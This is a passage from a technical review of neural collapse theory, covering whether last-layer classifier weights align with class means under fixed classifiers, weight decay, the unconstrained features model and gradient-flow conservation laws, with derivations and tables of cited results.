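The central path also lets Han and colleagues say how the features would move if the classifier were always optimal. They treat the features as free variables, assume a zero global mean and no weight decay, and after every small step rescale the features so that the within-class covariance is the identity. What matters then is the matrix $\Sigma_W^{-1/2}M$, a signal-to-noise ratio, with singular values $\omega_1, \dots, \omega_{C-1}$. The loss depends on nothing else:

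$$L = \frac12\sum_{j=1}^{C-1}\frac{1}{\omega_j^2 + C}.$$

Each singular value obeys

$$c_1\log\omega_j + c_2\,\omega_j^2 + c_3\,\omega_j^4 = a_j + t,$$

where t is time, the constants $c_1, c_2, c_3$ are positive and the same for all j, and $a_j$ depends on the starting value. As t grows it swamps $a_j$, so the ratio between any two singular values goes to 1, and the rescaled class means approach a simplex frame. All the values grow without limit, which is collapse, but only as the fourth root of time, so each doubling takes about sixteen times as long as the one before. *Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse* studies a similar flow, also with the classifier always at its optimum, and proves that within-class variability strictly decreases until it reaches zero.

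The theorem proves that weights and means align in the rescaled coordinates. Han and colleagues justify the rescaling because the least-squares classifier gives the same predictions if we multiply all features by an invertible matrix. But this multiplication can change the angles between weights and means, as the change of units showed. The weights and means may therefore not align in the network's own coordinates if the within-class scatter there is lopsided in the directions that separate the classes.

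### A fixed classifier

*Inducing Neural Collapse in Imbalanced Learning* fixes the weights instead of the features. It sets W to a random simplex frame before training and never updates it. Its theoretical analysis treats the features as free vectors with a cap on their length, chosen to minimise the cross-entropy. The paper proves that every feature then has the maximum length and points exactly along the weight vector of its class.

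The proof looks at one example of class k. At the optimum its feature h must be a positive multiple of

$$(1-p_k)\,w_k - \sum_{j\ne k} p_j w_j,$$

where $p_j$ is the predicted probability of class j. Taking the dot product with the weight vector of a wrong class shows that $h\cdot w_j$ is negative and proportional to $p_j$. But $p_j$ is also proportional to $e^{h\cdot w_j}$. Two wrong classes can satisfy both conditions only if their scores are equal, because $e^x/x$ is strictly monotone for negative x. All wrong classes then have the same probability, and since the weight vectors of a simplex frame sum to zero, the expression above reduces to a multiple of $w_k$.

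In this model, each example's features are optimized separately, so the result holds however many examples each class has. It again requires the fixed side, here the weights, to form a simplex frame. If we freeze the weights at the stretched vectors from the max-margin example, the feature direction that gives class 2 the largest margin over the other two classes is 33 degrees away from class 2's weight vector. Alignment is therefore optimal for either side when the other is fixed at a simplex frame, but not when it is fixed at a lopsided one.

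A real network cannot place its features freely, so it matters how well it trains with a classifier frame fixed in advance. On balanced CIFAR10, a ResNet with the frozen frame reached 92.6% test accuracy, against 93.1% with a learned classifier. The paper focuses on unbalanced data, where it pairs the frozen frame with a new loss that only pulls each feature toward its class's weight vector. When the smallest class was 2% the size of the largest, this combination generally gave higher cosines between weights and means, and a lower squared alignment distance, than ordinary training. The exceptions were ResNet on STL10 and DenseNet on CIFAR100. Because the experiment changes both the loss and the classifier, we can't credit the better alignment to the frozen frame alone.

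*Neural Collapse by Design* tested the same combination on balanced data. Accuracy was within 0.2 points of cross-entropy with a learned classifier on all four datasets, including ImageNet. The average squared distance between features and the weight vectors of their classes was 0.58 on CIFAR10 and 0.59 on CIFAR100, compared with 0.59 and 0.83 for ordinary training. This distance reflects lengths and scatter as well as angles, but the results suggest that fixing the weights in the ideal shape doesn't guarantee that a real network's features will match them.

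Markou, Ajanthan and Gould (2024), in *Guiding Neural Collapse*, compared the frozen frame with one that moves. Their method computes the simplex frame nearest to the current class means at every training step and uses it as the classifier. It averages the means over recent batches, and a small penalty keeps the new frame close to the last one, because several frames can be equally near. They ran each method with five random seeds for 200 epochs. The median test accuracies at the end were:

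| Dataset and network | Learned weights | Frozen frame | Nearest frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, ResNet18 | 84.0 | 84.5 | 84.8 |
| CIFAR10, VGG13 | 90.3 | 72.5 | 91.0 |
| CIFAR100, ResNet50 | 51.3 | 48.0 | 50.5 |
| CIFAR100, VGG13 | 67.5 | 62.8 | 67.1 |
| STL10, ResNet50 | 63.6 | 64.3 | 62.8 |
| STL10, VGG13 | 81.6 | 79.5 | 79.9 |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 60.0 | 61.5 | 65.4 |

The frozen frame did worse than learned weights in four of the seven rows. The worst was VGG13 on CIFAR10, where the frozen frame's accuracy ranged from 56.9% to 90.5% depending on the seed. The nearest frame had no such failure, and after 50 epochs it was ahead of learned weights in every row. Most of that lead came from faster training. Markou and colleagues note that on ImageNet, learned weights with the same optimiser reach 65.5% after 350 epochs.

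Their alignment measurements are weaker evidence. They used the product measure, which can miss a misalignment. And when a method sets the weights to the frame nearest the means, part of the agreement is guaranteed by the method itself.

### Class means as the classifier

The most direct way to test whether the weights need training is to replace them with the class means. *Neural Collapse by Design* does this for supervised contrastive learning, which trains a network without a classifier. The loss pulls together the features of examples with the same label and pushes apart those with different labels. These features come from a small extra block of layers, the projection head, and are scaled to length 1. The usual practice is to remove the projection head after training, freeze the network and train a linear classifier on top, which is called linear probing. The paper instead keeps the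 projection head and sets each weight vector to the mean of its class.

| Classifier | CIFAR10 | CIFAR100 | ImageNet-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on frozen features | 95.0 | 73.9 | 84.8 | 75.1 |
| Class means | 95.0 | 73.9 | 86.8 | 75.1 |

Computing the class means takes one pass through the data, and they matched the trained classifier on three datasets and beat it by two points on ImageNet-100. The paper also proves that, for balanced classes, the contrastive loss has the same global minimisers as a cross-entropy-like loss that uses the class means as weights. It concludes that class means are the right classifier throughout training. The theorem doesn't prove this, because two losses can have the same global minimisers and still differ everywhere else.

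The trained classifier did not line up with the class means. The paper reports an alignment error of 0.99 on CIFAR10 and 1.03 on CIFAR100 for linear probing, compared with 0 by definition when the class means themselves are the classifier. This setting is close to that of the fixed-feature theorems, but the result doesn't contradict them, because the frozen features had not fully collapsed, the cross-entropy theorem guarantees alignment only in a limit that training approaches very slowly, and the probe uses features from before the projection head. The result does show that ordinary training on frozen features can produce a classifier that is as accurate as the class means but far from aligned with them.

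### Which side follows which

Accuracy doesn't show which side follows the other, because networks classify about equally well with learned weights, weights from a simplex frame or class means. The difficulty of fitting each side is better evidence. Fitting the last layer to fixed features is a convex problem with few unknowns (5,120 weights for 512 features and 10 classes), while moving the features to a fixed frame means retraining every layer below. This fits the central path, as well as Markou and colleagues' finding that networks train faster and more reliably when the frame adapts to the features than when the features must move to a fixed frame. So if one side follows the other more in ordinary training, it is probably the weights.

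The features would still depend on the weights. *Inducing Neural Collapse in Imbalanced Learning* describes how the cross-entropy gradient pulls each feature toward the weight vector of its own class and pushes it away from the others. It also pulls each weight vector toward the features of its class and pushes it away from the rest. The loss therefore moves each side only along combinations of the other side's vectors, so the weights helped to shape the frame they seem to follow.

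## Does weight decay make alignment the best solution?

When the class means are stretched, the best weights for fixed features are the pseudo-inverse of the class means, which doesn't line up with the means themselves. In ordinary training the features can change too, and weight decay penalizes some combinations of features and weights more than others, even when they produce the same scores.

The earlier change of units is the simplest case. Take three classes, one example per class, and weights equal to the means, with the squared entries of W and M each adding up to 3. Multiplying the first coordinate of every mean by r and dividing the first coordinate of every weight vector by r leaves every score unchanged, but the total of the squared entries becomes 3 + 1.5(r² + 1/r²). This total is 9.4 at r = 2 and reaches its minimum of 6 at r = 1, where the weights and means coincide. A penalty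 on the squared entries of both W and M therefore favours the aligned version.

### A model with a penalty on both sides

To extend this from one change of units to all possible weights and features, theorists use the unconstrained features model. It treats the features as free variables, so training can place each example's feature vector anywhere. The justification is that a large enough network can produce almost any features for its training examples. With N = nC examples, Zhu and colleagues minimise

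$$\frac1N\sum_{c,i}\ell(Wh_{c,i}+b,\;c)+\frac{\lambda_W}{2}\|W\|_F^2+\frac{\lambda_H}{2}\|H\|_F^2,$$

where ℓ is the cross-entropy and $h_{c,i}$ is the feature vector of example i of class c. They also put a penalty of strength $\lambda_b$ on the bias.

The model needs penalties on both the weights and the features. Multiplying all features by 10 and dividing all weights by 10 keeps the scores the same and cuts the weight penalty by a factor of 100. If only the weights are penalized, repeating this rescaling keeps lowering the total loss. The weights then shrink toward zero while the features grow without bound, as Zhou, Li and colleagues (2022) note in *On the Optimization Landscape of Neural Collapse under MSE Loss*, and no best solution exists.

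### Where both gradients vanish

At any minimum, the gradients with respect to W and H are both zero. Let G be the C × N matrix of derivatives of the data loss with respect to the scores. The chain rule gives

$$GH^T+\lambda_W W=0,\qquad W^TG+\lambda_H H=0.$$

Multiply the first equation by $W^T$ from the left and the second by $H^T$ from the right. Both now contain the term $W^TGH^T$, so the remaining terms must be equal:

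$$W^TW=\frac{\lambda_H}{\lambda_W}\,HH^T.$$

Zhu and colleagues prove that this identity holds at every critical point of their objective (every point where the gradient is zero), including those that are poor solutions. The proof doesn't rely on cross-entropy, so the identity also holds for any differentiable loss on the scores. If the two penalties are equally strong, the identity implies that the balance matrix $W^TW-HH^T$ is zero.

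The two sides of the identity are p × p matrices with the same eigenvectors and eigenvalues, so the weights and features span the same subspace and have the same relative sizes across its directions. This already excludes the pseudo-inverse example, in which the weights are small in the directions where the means are large.

$W^TW$ is a sum over classes, so it doesn't depend on their order, and the identity therefore doesn't match each weight vector with its own class. If the weights equal the means and we swap the weight vectors of classes 2 and 3, the identity still holds, although the classifier now mislabels every example of those two classes. More generally, replacing W by QW, where Q is any C × C orthogonal matrix (a rotation or reflection), leaves $W^TW$ unchanged.

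### Matching each weight vector to its own class

The scores provide the missing information. If the features have collapsed and average to zero, then $HH^T=nMM^T$, and the identity becomes $W^TW=\kappa^2MM^T$, where $\kappa=\sqrt{n\lambda_H/\lambda_W}$. If the score matrix $WM$ is also symmetric and positive semidefinite (it has no negative eigenvalues), alignment follows in three steps.

1. Two matrices with the same $A^TA$ differ only by an orthogonal factor on the left. Hence $W=\kappa QM^T$ for some orthogonal Q, and $WM=\kappa Q(M^TM)$.
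2. This is a polar decomposition, which splits a matrix into an orthogonal factor and a positive semidefinite one. Squaring removes the orthogonal factor: $(WM)^T(WM)=\kappa^2(M^TM)^2$. A positive semidefinite matrix has only one positive semidefinite square root. Since WM and $\kappa M^TM$ are both such roots, they are equal.
3. So $QM^TM=M^TM$. The columns of $M^TM$ span the same space as those of $M^T$, which means that Q leaves $M^T$ unchanged too, and $W=\kappa M^T$.

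The argument never uses a simplex frame. It works for class means of any shape, as long as the scores have the required form. The three-class examples show what each condition contributes:

| Case | $W^TW$ proportional to $MM^T$? | WM symmetric, no negative eigenvalues? | Alignment distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| W is the pseudo-inverse of stretched means | no | yes | 0.63 |
| Simplex frames, turned by 40° | yes | no, not symmetric | 0.68 |
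| Simplex frame, weights of classes 2 and 3 swapped | yes | no, one eigenvalue is negative | 1.41 |
| Stretched means, W equal to $M^T$ | yes | yes | 0 |

The swapped case shows that symmetry alone isn't enough. *Cross Entropy versus Label Smoothing* (Guo, Ross and colleagues, 2024) states its version of the result for symmetric score matrices, but the swapped case is a counterexample. This error doesn't affect the paper's main theorem, because the score matrix at the optimum has no negative eigenvalues.

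### Why the best scores are symmetric

Whether the best scores have this form depends on the loss and the data. To find out, we can remove W and H from the problem. For a given score matrix Z = WH, the cheapest way to split Z into weights and features costs

$$\min_{WH=Z}\ \frac{\lambda_W}{2}\|W\|_F^2+\frac{\lambda_H}{2}\|H\|_F^2=\sqrt{\lambda_W\lambda_H}\,\|Z\|_*,$$

where $\|Z\|_*$, the nuclear norm, is the sum of the singular values of Z. To see why, consider a single singular value σ. The weights contribute a factor u and the features a factor v, with uv = σ. The cost $\lambda_Wu^2/2+\lambda_Hv^2/2$ is at least $\sqrt{\lambda_W\lambda_H}\,uv$, with equality when $\lambda_Wu^2=\lambda_Hv^2$. The formula needs at least as many feature dimensions as Z has nonzero singular values, and p ≥ C is always enough.

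We now choose Z and b to minimise the cross-entropy plus a multiple of the nuclear norm. Both terms are convex, so averaging several equally good solutions can't increase the objective. We can therefore do two rounds of averaging.

We first shuffle the examples within each class. This changes neither the loss nor the nuclear norm, so we can replace each example's scores with the average over its class. Guo and colleagues prove this step. The best scores are therefore the same for all examples in a class.

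In the second round, relabel the classes, which permutes the rows of Z and the class blocks of its columns together. The objective doesn't change if all classes have the same number of examples, because the cross-entropy treats all classes alike. The average over all C! relabellings can contain only two different numbers, one for the correct class and one for the wrong classes. Adding a constant to all scores of an example leaves the cross-entropy unchanged but raises the nuclear norm, so the scores of each example must sum to zero. The class scores at the optimum are therefore

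$$\bar Z=a\,(C I-J),\qquad a\ge 0.$$

A negative a would favour the wrong classes, so a = 0 would give both a lower cross-entropy and a smaller penalty. The optimum is unique because the cross-entropy is strictly convex except along shifts that add the same constant to all of an example's logits, and the nuclear norm penalises those shifts.

The matrix $\bar Z$ is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues, so the weights align with the means. The class means also form a simplex frame, because $M^TM$ is a multiple of $I-J/C$. The relabelling step works only when the classes are the same size, so the argument doesn't carry over to unbalanced data.

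### The optimum in numbers

Zhu and colleagues prove the same result by a different route. They find a lower bound for the objective and check when it holds with equality. For balanced classes and p ≥ C, every global minimum has weight vectors of equal length in a simplex frame, and

$$h_{c,i}=\sqrt{\frac{\lambda_W}{n\lambda_H}}\;w_c$$

for every example i of class c. The n under the root appears because n feature vectors share one weight vector. Making the weight vector longer costs once, while making the features longer costs n times.

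Guo and colleagues also derive how large the scores are. Set $s=\sqrt{CN\lambda_W\lambda_H}$. If s < 1, then

$$a=\frac1C\log\left(\frac Cs-C+1\right),$$

which simplifies to a probability of s/C for each wrong class. If s ≥ 1, the penalties are too strong and the best solution is W = 0 and H = 0. (Their printed formulas for W and H are too large by a factor of √C each, because the product of the two doesn't give back these scores.)

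As an example, take the penalties that Zhu and colleagues used in one experiment, $\lambda_W=0.01$ and $\lambda_H=0.00001$, on CIFAR10, which has 10 classes and 5,000 training images in each. Then s = 0.22, and the model behaves as follows at its optimum:

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Feature vector divided by its weight vector | 0.45 |
| Length of each weight vector | 2.68 |
| Length of each feature vector | 1.20 |
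| Probability of the correct class | 0.80 |
| Probability of each wrong class | 0.022 |
| Penalty on the weights | 0.36 |
| Penalty on the features | 0.36 |

The two penalties are equal, as the identity requires. The probability of the correct class stops at 0.80 because larger scores would increase the penalties more than they would reduce the classification loss.

With cross-entropy, we can also check the alignment from the gradient of W alone. As with fixed features, the data loss contributes $-qM^T$ if every wrong class has the same probability q. Adding the penalty and setting the sum to zero gives

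$$W=\frac{q}{\lambda_W}M^T.$$

Here q/λ_W is 0.0224/0.01 = 2.24, the inverse of 0.45. This version doesn't require the features to average to zero, so it also covers networks whose feature map ends in a ReLU. It assumes that the wrong classes have equal probabilities instead of deriving this. It also holds only at a critical point, and no critical point exists unless something limits the size of the features.

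### Can training get stuck elsewhere?

The problem in Z is convex, but the objective in W and H is not, so training could still stop at a poor solution. Zhu and colleagues show that the model has no poor local minima if p > C. Every critical point that isn't a global minimum is a strict saddle, where the objective curves downward in at least one direction.

The proof uses the spare feature dimension to build a downward direction. Since p > C, there is a unit vector u orthogonal to every weight vector. By the identity, u is also orthogonal to every feature. Suppose we add $\varepsilon\,\alpha u^T$ to W and $\varepsilon\,u\beta^T$ to H, where α has one entry per class and β one per example. The cross terms vanish, so the scores change by exactly $\varepsilon^2\alpha\beta^T$. With the best ratio of $\|\alpha\|$ to $\|\beta\|$, the penalty rises by $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{\lambda_W\lambda_H}\,\|\alpha\|\|\beta\|$.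 The data loss can fall by about $\varepsilon^2\|G\|\,\|\alpha\|\|\beta\|$, where $\|G\|$ is the largest singular value of G. So the total loss can decrease whenever $\|G\|$ exceeds $\sqrt{\lambda_W\lambda_H}$. Otherwise, the point satisfies the optimality condition of the convex problem and is a global minimum.

The origin, where all weights and features are zero, is an example. There, $\|G\|$ is $1/\sqrt{CN}$, or 0.0014 for CIFAR10, and $\sqrt{\lambda_W\lambda_H}$ is 0.0003 with the penalties above. The origin is a saddle, and the aligned solution has a lower loss. The two numbers become equal at s = 1, where the optimum moves to the origin.

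Known results on strict saddles then imply that gradient descent from a random start almost surely reaches a global minimum of the model, but they don't show how long this takes. *On the Optimization Landscape of Neural Collapse under MSE Loss* notes the same limitation of its own theorem.

Zhu and colleagues took the theorem to mean that the choice of optimiser shouldn't matter, and their runs with three optimisers agreed. Each run used a weight decay of 0.0005, so the experiments don't show what would happen without weight decay. The theorem also covers only optimisers that minimise the penalised objective, so it doesn't cover decoupled weight decay. Even together, the two measures Zhu and colleagues used can miss a component of the class means that is orthogonal to all the weights. The identity rules out such a component at an exact critical point of the penalised model, but a network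 that stops training after 200 epochs is only near one.

Guo and colleagues measured the alignment distance in ResNets trained for 800 epochs on CIFAR10, CIFAR100 and STL10, using SGD with a weight decay of 0.0005. They trained with either cross-entropy or label smoothing, which replaces part of the target with equal shares for all classes. The distance stayed low and similar under both losses. It also changed little when they varied the amount of smoothing, while the scatter within classes and the deviation from the simplex pattern both increased at very small and very large amounts. This fits the polar argument, in which alignment doesn't depend on a simplex frame. However, the experiment didn't vary the weight decay, so the results don't establish that the decay causes the alignment.

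### Other losses and other dimensions

Squared error separates alignment from the simplex frame most clearly. Zhou and colleagues analyse the same model with this loss and balanced classes. If $\lambda_W\lambda_H<1/(NC)$, which is again the condition $s<1$, every global minimum has collapsed features, and each class mean is $\sqrt{\lambda_W/(n\lambda_H)}$ times its weight vector. Otherwise the weights and features are all zero. Cross-entropy and squared error share this condition because their gradients agree where all scores are zero and the bias is optimal.

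The alignment between weight vectors and class means holds for every number of feature dimensions, but the shape of the class means varies:

- With p = C−1, the means form a simplex frame.
- With p < C−1, a simplex frame doesn't fit. The means form the best approximation to one that p dimensions allow, with unequal lengths and angles.
- With p ≥ C, the shape depends on the bias penalty. The means form a simplex frame if $\lambda_b\le s/(1-s)$, which is 0.29 for s = 0.22. As the penalty grows beyond this value, the angles between the means shrink toward 90 degrees.

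In the limit of an infinite bias penalty, which is equivalent to having no bias, the means are orthogonal and the weights are exact multiples of them. But these are the raw means, whose average isn't zero. If we centre the means but not the weights, the cosine between the two matrices is $\sqrt{(C-1)/C}$, so the alignment distance is 0.32 for ten classes and 0.61 for three. Subtracting the average weight vector from the weights brings the distance back to zero. A network trained with squared error and no bias could therefore match the theorem exactly and still look misaligned by the 2020 definition.

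For squared error without a bias, Zhou and colleagues prove that every critical point is a global minimum or a strict saddle for any p. With a bias, their proof requires p > C, but they believe the restriction is unnecessary.

In *Are All Losses Created Equal*, Zhou, You and colleagues (2022) extend the cross-entropy results to losses that have a lower bound depending only on the total gap between the wrong scores and the correct score, and that reach this bound only if all wrong scores are equal. Label smoothing meets this condition, as does focal loss, which gives less weight to examples that the network already classifies well. The result on saddles holds for any smooth convex loss when p > C. Focal loss is convex only in part of the space, for example where the correct class has a probability of at least 0.21, so they prove the result for focal loss only there. They also trained a wide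 ResNet on CIFAR10 for 800 epochs with each of four losses, and the product measure fell to a small value every time.

### How the decay removes the useless part of the weights

These theorems describe the end point. One piece of the way there is the exponential decay that Xiao and colleagues prove for fixed features and squared error. Gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with very small steps, changes the weights at the rate

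$$\frac{dW}{dt}=-(WH-Y)H^T-\lambda W,$$

where Y is the matrix of targets. Let $W_\perp$ be the part of W at right angles to all the features. The first term has no such part, because each of its rows is a combination of feature vectors. What remains is $dW_\perp/dt=-\lambda W_\perp$, so

$$\|W_\perp(t)\|_F=e^{-\lambda t}\,\|W_\perp(0)\|_F.$$

The squared error plays no role in this derivation. Any loss that depends only on the scores gives the same rate.

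Xiao and colleagues point out that their formula predicts faster subspace alignment with stronger decay, but they leave the test to future work.

The result only places the weights in the same subspace as the features, which is weaker than alignment. It also imposes no constraint if the features span all p dimensions, which they can easily do before collapse, when thousands of examples scatter around their class means. Then $W_\perp$ is zero from the start, and any alignment must come from fitting the data and weight decay together.

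### Is a penalty on features a fair stand-in for weight decay?

Practitioners apply weight decay to the weights of every layer, not to the features those layers produce. Pan (2023), in *Mathematical Guarantees of Near-Optimal Cross-Entropy Loss Through Neural Collapse*, calls the assumption that features can be optimised freely unrealistic, since changing the weights of earlier layers can have quite different effects from changing the features directly, even in very large networks.

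Zhu and colleagues answer that decay on all layers limits the features indirectly. If the inputs are bounded, the sizes of the weight matrices set an upper bound on the size of the features. But the derivation of the identity requires the penalty on H to be the same in every direction, and a limit on total size doesn't guarantee that.

For example, suppose the features come from one linear layer, H = VX, where X holds the inputs, and W and V have the same weight decay. Setting both gradients to zero now gives $W^TW=VV^T$, so the weights match the layer V rather than the features. If V is the smallest matrix that produces H, then $VV^T = H(X^TX)^{\dagger}H^T$, where $X^TX$ contains the dot products between the inputs. This is proportional to $HH^T$ if the inputs are orthogonal and equally long. Real images are not, so decay on V penalizes some feature directions more than others.

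Zhu and colleagues also tested the stand-in directly by training ResNet18 with penalties on the last-layer weights, the bias and the features instead of decay on all weights. They used the penalty strengths from the numerical case above. The measures of collapse behaved similarly under both setups. Test accuracy was 99.57% on MNIST and 77.92% on CIFAR10, against 99.60% and 78.42% with decay on all weights. To check the assumption of free features, they gave the CIFAR10 images random labels, so that the inputs carried no useful information about the classes. Networks wide enough to memorise the labels still collapsed, and wider networks did so more strongly. Both tests support the model for networks with plenty of spare capacity, but they used the product measure, so they are better evidence for symmetric scores than for aligned weights.

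In one design, a feature penalty is exactly equivalent to weight decay on the scaling factors of batch normalisation. Batch normalisation rescales each coordinate of a layer's output across the batch, then multiplies it by a trainable factor γ. Pan studies networks that apply weight decay to these factors as well as to the weights. Suppose the normalisation is the last step before the linear layer, it uses the whole training set, and the features average to zero. The sum of all squared features is then N‖γ‖², so a penalty of λ/2 times ‖γ‖² is the same as a feature penalty with $\lambda_H=\lambda/N$. For CIFAR10 with λ = 0.0005, $\lambda_H$ is $10^{-8}$. The formulas above then give features about √10 ≈ 3.2 times as long as the weights and a probability of 0.9986 for the correct class.

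This value also shows that $\lambda_H$ can't simply be the network's own weight decay. With $\lambda_W=\lambda_H=0.0005$ on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and about 1.28 million images, s is about 18, so the model's best solution would be zero weights and zero features. With λ/N in place of $\lambda_H$, s is 0.016.

Pan's own theorem shows that, for a network with batch normalisation, weight decay and no bias, a cross-entropy close to its optimum forces the average cosine between features of the same class toward 1, and the average between classes toward −1/(C−1). It doesn't treat the features as free variables, and unlike the theorems on the optimum, it applies to networks that haven't fully reached it. But it covers only the features, so extending it to the weights requires something like the equation $W=(q/\lambda_W)M^T$.

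*Neural Collapse in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) keeps the free features but places a chain of linear layers on top of them, penalizes every weight matrix, and derives alignment between weights and features at the optimum. There, each weight matrix times its own transpose is a multiple of the identity or of the identity's best low-rank approximation, so the weights and features again align without forming a simplex frame. *Wide Neural Networks Trained with Weight Decay Provably Exhibit Neural Collapse* (2024) removes the free features and derives collapse for networks of nonlinear layers followed by linear ones, from balance between the layers and a close fit to the training data.

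## Does gradient descent align them without weight decay?

The theorems about weight decay need a penalty on both the weights and the features. Without it, rescaling the feature coordinates and adjusting the weights to compensate leaves the loss unchanged, so the loss alone can't favour alignment. The path that gradient descent takes might still favour it. The argument that it does relies on balance, meaning how closely the weights and features match in size, and on the margin, the gap between the correct class's score and the highest score of any other class.

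### What gradient flow conserves

In the unconstrained features model, let G again be the matrix of derivatives of the data loss with respect to the scores. Suppose that W and H have the same weight decay λ, which may be zero. Gradient flow then changes them at the rates

$$\frac{dW}{dt}=-GH^T-\lambda W,\qquad \frac{dH}{dt}=-W^TG-\lambda H.$$

The product rule gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}(W^TW)=-(HG^TW+W^TGH^T)-2\lambda W^TW,$$

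$$\frac{d}{dt}(HH^T)=-(HG^TW+W^TGH^T)-2\lambda HH^T.$$

The terms with G are identical, so they cancel when we subtract. For the balance matrix $B=W^TW-HH^T$ this leaves

$$\frac{dB}{dt}=-2\lambda B,\qquad B(t)=e^{-2\lambda t}B(0).$$

Without weight decay, the imbalance B keeps its initial value, whereas decay shrinks it exponentially toward the balanced state required at critical points of the penalised model.

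Du, Hu and Lee (2018), in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models*, proved the law without decay for any differentiable loss and any two consecutive layers with no nonlinear step between them. The features model fits this description if we treat H as a layer whose inputs each pick out one training example. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) calls the conserved quantity the "imbalance" and connects it to a symmetry, here the change of units, as Noether's theorem connects conservation laws to symmetries in physics.

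### How much misalignment an imbalance causes

Suppose there are three classes with one example each, the features have zero mean, and training with squared error has reached zero loss. The score matrix WM is then I − J/3, which has two nonzero singular values, both equal to 1. We can split the weights and means into two modes, which are directions in feature space. In each mode the weights have singular value a, the means have singular value b, and ab = 1. Without decay, a² − b² is still what it was at the start. Let it be 0 in one mode and 1.5 in the other:

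| Mode | a² − b² | a | b | ab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 1 |

The cosine between the weights and the means is

$$\rho=\frac{1+1}{\sqrt{(1+2)(1+0.5)}}=0.94,$$

and the alignment distance is 0.34, or about 20 degrees. The loss is already zero, so gradient descent has no reason to move, and the misalignment is permanent.

The imbalance disrupts alignment only if it differs between modes. If a² − b² were 1.5 in both modes, the weights would be twice as large as the means in every direction, and the alignment would be perfect. *From Lazy to Rich* (2024) studies this equal imbalance, where the balance matrix starts as a multiple of the identity, and proves that it persists throughout training.

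With cross-entropy, the scores never reach a final value. Keep the same imbalances, but let ab grow equally in both modes, so that ab is also the gap between the correct score and each wrong one:

| Score gap | Cross-entropy | Cosine | Alignment distance | Approximate time since gap 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.943 | 0.34 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.983 | 0.18 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 0.013 | 0.997 | 0.07 | 7 |
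| 10 | 0.00009 | 0.9993 | 0.04 | 400 |
| 20 | 0.000000004 | 0.9998 | 0.02 | 4 million |

The imbalance is the same in every row, but it matters less as a and b grow. The alignment distance is roughly 0.375 divided by the gap s. The last column gives the time gradient flow takes to reach each gap when the modes are balanced, where one unit of time is ten steps at a learning rate of 0.1. The gap grows at a rate of about $6se^{-s}$, so the time to reach it increases almost exponentially with s. The gap therefore grows like log t, and the alignment distance falls like 1/log t.

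### Why a small start helps

Most of the alignment can happen much earlier, while the weights and features are still growing from small values. Each mode in these examples follows

$$\frac{da}{dt}=g\,b,\qquad \frac{db}{dt}=g\,a,$$

where g measures how far the scores still are from fitting the labels. For squared error, g = 1 − ab. The sum a + b therefore grows at the rate g, while the difference a − b shrinks at the same rate. Their product, a² − b², stays constant. If a mode starts with a = 0.02 and b = 0 and grows until ab = 1, then a² − b² is still 0.0004, and a and b differ by only 0.02%.

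*Neural collapse with unconstrained features* (Mixon, Parshall and Pi, 2020) analyses gradient descent on the features model with squared error and no penalty. It first studies an approximation that holds while W and H are small. In this approximation, one part of the starting point grows like $e^{\sqrt n\,t}$, while the rest never exceeds a small multiple of its initial size. In the growing part, the features are copies of the weight vectors, up to scale, and the weight vectors sum to zero. This growth selects for alignment class by class. The balance matrix alone can't do so, because that matrix doesn't depend on the order of the classes.

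They also prove that if training starts exactly in this aligned state, it stays there, and the weights end in a simplex frame as long as the initial W has rank at least C−1. Numerical evidence connects the two theorems. In runs with three classes, three examples per class and 15 features, gradient descent stayed close to the aligned state throughout and ended closer to full collapse when the starting values were smaller, as the conservation law predicts. If W and H both start with norm ε, the norm of the balance matrix is at most 1.4ε², so making ε ten times smaller makes this bound a hundred times smaller.

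### Steps of ordinary size

The conservation law is exact only for infinitely small steps. After one step of size η without decay, the terms of order η still cancel, but the terms of order η² don't:

$$B_{\text{new}}=B+\eta^2\,(HG^TGH^T-W^TGG^TW).$$

Du and colleagues show for matrix factorisation that the imbalance stays small if the step size falls slightly faster than $1/\sqrt t$. The squares of such step sizes have a finite sum, which limits the total drift in the imbalance.

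The drift can even help, because in a single mode one step multiplies a² − b² by 1 − η²g². Ordinary steps therefore shrink the imbalance slightly while the scores still don't fit. Large steps also make unbalanced solutions unstable. For the loss ½(ab − 1)², the largest curvature at a minimum is a² + b², which is 2 for a balanced mode and 2.5 for the unbalanced mode in the table. Gradient descent can settle at a minimum only if the step size is below 2 divided by the curvature, so the limit is 1 for the balanced mode and 0.8 for the unbalanced one. A step size of 0.9 therefore rules out the unbalanced solution. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Linear Networks Beyond the Edge of Stability* (2025) proves that the balanced minimum is the flattest in deep linear networks generally.

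*Symmetry Breaking at the Edge of Stability via Central Flow Analysis* (2026) studies such conservation laws when the curvature is at the limit that the step size allows, so that training oscillates. It models the average path as gradient flow plus a correction that depends on the oscillations. Away from the limit, the correction is zero and the laws hold, but at the limit the conserved quantities can drift. Large steps may therefore also produce balance without weight decay, but this depends on the learning rate and isn't guaranteed.

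### The largest margin for free weights and features

Balance says how the weights and features share the work, but not which scores they produce. For cross-entropy, Ji, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *An Unconstrained Layer-Peeled Perspective on Neural Collapse*, answer this with the margin. They use the features model with balanced classes, no bias and no penalty on anything. The margin q is the smallest gap, over all training examples, between the correct score and the highest wrong score. They prove that

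$$q\le\frac{\|W\|_F^2+\|H\|_F^2}{2(C-1)\sqrt n},$$

with equality exactly when the network has fully collapsed and W and H have equal norms. The proof has four steps.

1. Subtract the average weight vector from every weight vector. The gaps don't change, and the norm of W can't increase.
2. For an example of class k with feature vector h, add up its C−1 gaps. The weight vectors now sum to zero, so the total is $C\,w_k\cdot h$, and therefore $w_k\cdot h\ge\frac{C-1}{C}q$.
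3. For any two vectors, $w_k\cdot h\le\frac12\left(\|w_k\|^2/\sqrt n+\sqrt n\,\|h\|^2\right)$.
4. Combine steps 2 and 3 and add up over all nC examples. The result is the bound.

Equality in step 3 requires $w_k=\sqrt n\,h$ for the feature $h$ of every example in class k, so the weights align with the class means and the features within each class collapse. Equality in step 2 requires all the gaps to be equal, which produces the simplex frame.

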